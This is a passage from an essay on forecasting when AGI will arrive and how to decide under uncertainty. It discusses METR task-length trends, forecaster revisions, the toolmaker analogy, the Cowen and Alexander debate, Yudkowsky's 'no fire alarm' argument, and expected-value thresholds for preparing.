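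Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative for the estimate, because Anthropic redacted it. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Even so, the report surprised people who already expected fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar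 work will arrive before 2028. Six months earlier, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had put a similar milestone around 2050.

Neither forecasts of faster progress nor forecasts of slower progress have been clearly more accurate. In 2022, superforecasters and many experts underestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027* overestimated progress in 2025, and the same group's model then underestimated it in 2026. A group that revises its dates every few months reacts quickly to evidence, but it can also overreact to a single report, and most of the evidence behind this one is secret.

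Progress on tests may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. When METR updated its measure in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure. The update included tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations of AI and found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on mathematics and code by checking its answers automatically, but nobody can check the choice of a research direction this way.

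Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger claim from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For an 80% success rate, he finds that extending METR's measure gives task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's real ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real tasks followed the same trend at 131 days per doubling, they would lag the tests by only 22 months. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real task lengths grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts. This matters more, because a gap that keeps widening could delay AGI far longer. However, this finding rests on four months of data from one company, and another few months could change it.

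Forecasting AGI from a trend in task length also requires deciding what length would count as AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in August that they didn't know what time horizon would correspond to full coding automation, or whether any finite one would. They now also use a simpler model based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup factor minus 1) doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a factor of 20. Under these three estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028.

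### The exponent of matrix multiplication

These forecasts were all about what AI would be able to do. People had also guessed what it would find, and they were wrong in at least one famous case.

Multiplying two matrices, here square tables of numbers with *n* rows and columns, takes about *n*³ operations by the ordinary method. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81, and later researchers got it to about 2.37. It can't go below 2, because a computer has to write down each of the *n*² numbers in the answer. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be exactly 2.

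In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, and other researchers have since proved the result again. OpenAI's November paper proved that no method can have a lower exponent, and the proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4 has been formalized in Lean. For matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the ordinary method takes a trillion operations and the best possible method takes about a billion. If the exponent had been 2, the best possible method would have taken 100 million.

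Extending the trend would not have helped, because the exponent had been falling for decades and nothing in its history showed that it would stop at 9/4. The experts who expected 2 had thought about the problem far more carefully than the survey respondents had thought about the end of human labour. This is one hand-picked case, and mathematicians' guesses about open problems may usually be right, but it shows that a forecast can depend on an assumption that nobody recognises as a risk. Someone predicting in 2016 when AI would settle the exponent could have been right, but anyone predicting when AI would prove that it was 2 would have been wrong whatever date they chose.

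## How far our position on AGI resembles the toolmaker's, and what follows for decisions

According to step 2 of the toolmaker argument, we are in the same position with AGI as the toolmaker was with modern warfare. We know more about AGI than he knew about missiles, so whether the step holds depends on how much that extra knowledge helps us predict AGI.

### What we know that the toolmaker didn't

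The largest difference is the time horizon. More than two million years passed between the first stone tools and the first missiles. A forecast made now of AGI in 2050 covers 24 years, a period about 80,000 times shorter. AGI may need new ideas, as the missile did, but far fewer can emerge in 24 years unless research becomes much faster.

Our position differs from the toolmaker's in that several companies are trying to build AGI, whereas nobody in the Stone Age was trying to build a missile. Andrew Ng once compared worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a reply that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while researchers already devote huge resources to making AI more capable. Still, having a goal is weak evidence that people will reach it. Alchemists failed for centuries to turn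 lead into gold, even though they knew gold existed.

Some philosophers would say that AGI researchers are making the alchemists' mistake, because brains show only that living things can be intelligent. Fisher and Severini count John Searle among those who think intelligence depends on biology. This objection matters less if AGI means a system that does most intellectual work, since a machine could do that work without being truly intelligent. Unlike the alchemists, who never made any gold, AI researchers already have systems that do some of the work.

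Researchers can test these systems and measure how fast they improve, but the results are hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues note that a system that outperforms people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% requires. Brooks (2017) warns that we can't generalise from a machine's performance on one task as we do from a person's. His example was a program that could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" without knowing whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Today's models can answer that question, but their abilities are still uneven, as METR found when it asked them to design evaluations.

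Our position also differs from the toolmaker's because AGI forecasts can change when AGI arrives, whereas the toolmaker could not have affected the missile by predicting it. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore noticed the trend in 1965, and chip companies later planned around it because each expected to fall behind otherwise. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Fisher and Severini think AGI could become inevitable in much the same way, if enough powerful competitors believe it is inevitable and race to build it first.

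### What we still don't know

Evans contrasts AGI with the Apollo programme. Apollo's engineers had a theory of gravity and knew how far away the moon was, so they could calculate whether a rocket would get there. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence, so although they can measure how fast models are improving, they can't calculate how much further the models have to go. In this respect they are worse off than Cayley, who could calculate how much thrust his wing needed.

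Without a theory, people often argue from AI's past failures. Evans calls it a basic fallacy to infer that experts are wrong now because they were wrong before, though he thinks their earlier mistakes should make us hesitate.

The form of AGI is uncertain as well. Evans suggests it might be a hundred times more intelligent than a person, or much faster but no more intelligent. When people can't picture a technology, they may also forget that it will have limits. Brooks imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who would have no idea how it worked. Newton might not guess that it needs recharging, since his prisms worked forever, and he might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people make the same mistake when they treat future AI as all-powerful, and that nobody can refute claims about a machine with no known limits.

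Effects are even harder to foresee, because they depend on what other people do with the technology. The US military began launching GPS satellites in 1978 so it could aim bombs accurately, and nearly cancelled the programme several times. According to Brooks, GPS now helps synchronise the American electricity grid and helps farmers choose which seeds to plant in each part of a field. An engineer who knew every detail of the satellites in 1978 could not have deduced these uses from their design.

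Our position may become more like the toolmaker's if AI takes over its own development. Later systems could then depend on ideas that no person has had, and a few years of research could contain as many surprises as several decades do now. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI development. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and its abilities on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents try open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

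Our position therefore bears little resemblance to the toolmaker's on whether AGI is possible, and only a partial one on when it might arrive. The resemblance is much closer on what form AGI would take and what effects it would have.

### Whether the outcome is easier to predict than the route

Fisher and Severini report that in 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge called a technological "singularity" inevitable. He meant a point at which machines more intelligent than people would transform human life. He thought the technical route to it "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important".

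Vinge was right that an outcome can be more likely than any particular route to it because, as Gwern argued, only one route has to succeed. But three independent routes with a 30% chance each would give only about a 66% chance of AGI, which is far from inevitable, and a shared obstacle would lower that chance further. In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more cautious version of the claim, that the outcome was likely if current trends continued and superintelligence was technically feasible. The route also matters for safety, because different designs may need different safeguards.

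Fisher and Severini think disputes like this one depend mostly on beliefs about history, and people on both sides have misread historical trends. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal mining, predicted that the pace of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, prefers S-shaped curves, which level off. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%.

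Brooks uses the iPod as a good example of a trend that stopped. The storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year from 2003 to 2007, from 10 gigabytes to 160. Ten more years of doubling would have given about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPod in 2017 had 128, because customers already had room for all their music. Brooks judged AI itself less well. He called the success of deep learning, the method behind today's models, an isolated event, but AI has improved rapidly since.

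Evidence can settle some of these disagreements about history. Fisher and Severini cite economists who estimated that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, after 26 years the same pace of progress would take four times as much research effort. This is a good reason to expect a slowdown if people do all the research, but a weaker one if AI can supply the extra effort. Researchers can measure how much AI supplies. Even so, Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training and the same data often reach very different conclusions about AGI, which supports Fisher and Severini's view.

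Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. Suppose, for example, that a drug takes four years to find and eight to test in clinical trials. If AI makes the search ten times faster, the total falls only from 12 years to 8.4. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such delays as permanent, and want people to work on making trials faster too. Slow effects can still be large. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

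Slow institutions offer less protection against deliberate harm. A company needs permission to sell a new drug, but a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen would not seek permission. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a model that can help with this is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it. The terrorist still has to make and spread the pathogen, but these practical obstacles are different from the ones that delay a hospital in adopting new technology.

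### Cowen's argument from uncertainty and Alexander's reply

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (March 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that we should go ahead with it. He wrote that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario for AI, including human extinction, is unlikely. He also thought that people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the future, because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a changed world would work.

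Cowen still supported research on alignment, which aims to make AI act as people intend, and had helped to fund it. But he favored going ahead with AI because he saw no "ongoing stasis" option. Most living Americans have known only a world without radical technological change, in which their own country was dominant. He thought the technological stability was ending and American dominance might be too. If upheaval is coming anyway, he argued, we should at least get the benefits of AI in return. He also worried that China would take the lead if America waited, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement.

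In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers see an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth. Not knowing what it was going to do would hardly reassure us. Killing us might be only one of a hundred things the aliens could want, but that wouldn't make the chance 1%. The possibilities aren't equally likely, and we could make the number as small as we liked by listing more of them.

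Alexander also considers whether base rates could support Cowen, and argues that we can get almost any base rate by choosing what to compare AGI with. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests that the next one won't either. But he says that about a dozen times a human species or its ancestor gave rise to a more intelligent one, which then wiped it out. That is a loose account of human evolution, but it is enough to make his point. Another weakness of the record of inventions is that nobody would be alive to count one that had killed everyone.

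Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty doesn't work either. He says that if we know nothing about a statement, we should give it a probability of 50%. But suppose the aliens will do exactly one of three things: kill us, trade with us or ignore us. These can't each have a 50% chance, because the total would be 150%. Anyone who offers a probability therefore needs a reason beyond ignorance. Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33% after thinking about it at length, while Cowen called it a "distant possibility".

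A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* reached the more modest conclusion that radical uncertainty should make both optimists and pessimists less confident. Someone who is 99% sure that AI will be safe should become less sure, and so should someone who is 99% sure of disaster.

Alexander doesn't answer the better part of Cowen's case, his argument about stasis. We shouldn't compare the risks of AI with a safe, unchanging present if we can't have one. But this doesn't show we should develop AI as fast as possible, since governments and companies can also choose to go more slowly or take more precautions. Cowen also relies on forecasts of his own. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and thinks it could extend American dominance and help with other threats to humanity. These are predictions about the long-term effects of a radical technology, and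 he had said that nobody is good at making them.

*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* offers a more charitable reading, in which Cowen was defending our civilisation's habit of being optimistic about Knightian uncertainty (the kind nobody can quantify) and letting people act. Such a habit can be good even if nobody can predict each result. But the evidence for this one comes from inventions whose worst mistakes people survived and could learn from, so that evidence offers little reassurance about a mistake that might be final.

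Uncertainty doesn't show that AI will be disastrous, either. The If Anyone Builds It website separates "easy calls" from "hard calls". In 1939 Szilard could warn that atomic bombs were coming, which was an easy call, but he couldn't have said that the first test was six years away, which was a hard one. The website treats the date of smarter-than-human AI as a hard call but says we know that such AI would be lethal. Szilard had better grounds for his warning, because physicists could calculate how much energy fission releases. Nobody can similarly calculate what a superintelligent machine would do, and Wise found that people predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself.

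### Waiting for a fire alarm

Some people accept that AGI could be dangerous but want to wait for clearer signs that it is close. Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no sign will persuade everyone in time. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked groups of three students to fill out a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students placed with two actors who pretended not to care.

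Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish, so each tried to look calm while checking how the others reacted. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows they can leave without being laughed at. He expects no equivalent for AGI. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of MIRI, the research institute where he works, quotes his prediction that in the average case people who wait will not act "until after it's essentially over".

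Brooks expects plenty of warning, because he thinks people will meet many less capable machines before any superintelligent ones. He also expects grumpy and annoying machines to come first, then belligerent ones, and only then really malevolent ones. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's view, since there could be many warning signs that nobody acts on. Sarma and colleagues offer some support for Yudkowsky. AI has passed professional exams and other thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, but no single one led to a dramatic change in policy.

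At least one event has served as a partial alarm, though. In May 2023 leading AI researchers signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Fisher and Severini report that less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called the alarm bells "deafening" and proposed steps towards governing AI globally. The statement seems to have made it respectable for officials to discuss the subject, which is much of what Yudkowsky thinks an alarm does.

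Even perfect forecasters might give no warning. One of Yudkowsky's readers gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 rolls just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, if AGI needs a discovery that has a 5% chance of happening each year, a well-calibrated forecaster will say "about 20 years" every year until somebody makes it. AI progress has been steadier than this, so forecasters may give some warning, but they can't count on being able to.

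A warning is also useless if it comes too late for people to respond. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* raises this objection to the Anthropic head's proposal for laws that require transparency first and stricter rules once there is better evidence. Amodei reasonably fears that rules written too early would do little for safety. But he also thinks powerful AI may be only one or two years away, and governments often take longer than that to pass a law.

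Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell to argue for preparing early. If we knew that aliens would land in thirty years, we would begin preparing today, or at least make a schedule. Another computer scientist, Michael Littman, doubts that anyone can prepare for something so poorly understood, and compares the attempt to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that AI already exists, so researchers have something to work on. Their answer supports work on safeguards that can be tested on current models, but it is a weaker argument for preparing for dangers that only a very different kind of system would pose.

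### When preparation pays

In Szilard's account, Fermi called a 10% chance "remote", and Rabi objected that if he had pneumonia and his doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying, he would get excited about it. Rabi didn't need to know whether the 10% was exact, because he would have wanted to act at 5% or 20% as well.

Suppose AGI might cause a loss of 1,000, in any unit, and that preparation would use up 10 and halve the loss. If the probability of the loss is *p*, preparation saves 500 × *p* on average, which is more than 10 whenever *p* is above 2%. At Fermi's 10%, it saves 50, or five times the 10 used up. Someone who puts the danger at 5% and someone who puts it at 60% should therefore both prepare, without needing to settle their disagreement.

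Ord is right that we shouldn't bet our lives on experts' denials, but his rule doesn't determine how much to spend on preparation. Suppose experts call the danger impossible, such denials are wrong 1% of the time, and preparation would save 5 units of loss on average. Preparation would then be worth buying for 4 units but not for 10. The answer also depends heavily on whether preparation is expensive, ineffective or harmful.

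| Change to the example | Preparation pays if the danger is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 2% |
| It costs 100 instead of 10 | 20% |
| It prevents a twentieth of the loss instead of half | 20% |
| The same money would save 50 if spent on something else | 10% |
| It does 40 of harm if the danger never comes | 9% |
| It makes the danger 10 percentage points more likely | 12% |
| It costs 600 | Never |

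Preparing for a danger can make it more likely. In 1939 Szilard warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Germany never came close, but his warning helped to start the American programme that built the first one. A government that prepares for AGI by racing to build it first could likewise bring the danger closer.

Other harms are harder to see. Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. They add that a large enough disaster can seem to justify almost any spending. If the possible loss in the example were a billion instead of 1,000, preparation would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.000002%. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an AI disaster is above or below a number that small, so the calculation doesn't help in such a case.

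The example also assumes that people must prepare now or never. Suppose instead that they could wait and prepare just as well if a clear warning came in time. If there is a 50% chance of such a warning, preparing now is better than waiting only when the danger is above about 4%. With a 90% chance, that threshold rises to about 17%. So it matters whether Yudkowsky or Brooks is right about warnings, although someone who puts the danger at 20% should prepare now in either case.

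### Planning for several dates

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan for several scenarios instead of choosing one date. Some investments are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts, learning to evaluate AI systems and setting up forums for international coordination. Other policies make sense only on certain assumptions, such as strict safety rules that take effect soon if AGI is near, or a wait-and-see approach to jobs if it isn't. Officials who adopt such policies should state their assumptions and decide in advance what would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest that they could do so when AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself or automates more than half of AI research.

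They don't want these signs to trigger a response automatically, because people will disagree about whether AI has crossed a threshold and what that means. But planning a response in advance could help. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Officials who have rehearsed what to do if AI automates most AI research may similarly be less likely to wait to see how others react.

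The right evidence to wait for also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI systems can do in pre-release tests. They would base help for workers on job losses that have already begun. But retraining programs and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so governments have to start before they know how many people will need them. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, agrees that the case for acting now doesn't depend on knowing whether AI will eliminate jobs, change them gradually or create new ones.

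People with very different AI forecasts can agree on many precautions. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor et al. (2025) support independent audits, keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, and preventing AI from improving itself without monitoring. They also want more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm when other defences fail, and call it the most neglected protection against AI risks. Resilience is attractive when we don't know what form AGI will take, because a hospital that can keep working through a computer failure is better off whatever caused the failure.

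Still, every plan depends partly on the date. A five-year programme to train evaluators would be worthwhile if AGI is ten years away, but would produce nobody in time if it is two. Sarma and colleagues accept that if AGI arrives within the next few years, as some leaders of AI companies expect, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready. They therefore advise starting immediately, with whatever people can finish quickly.
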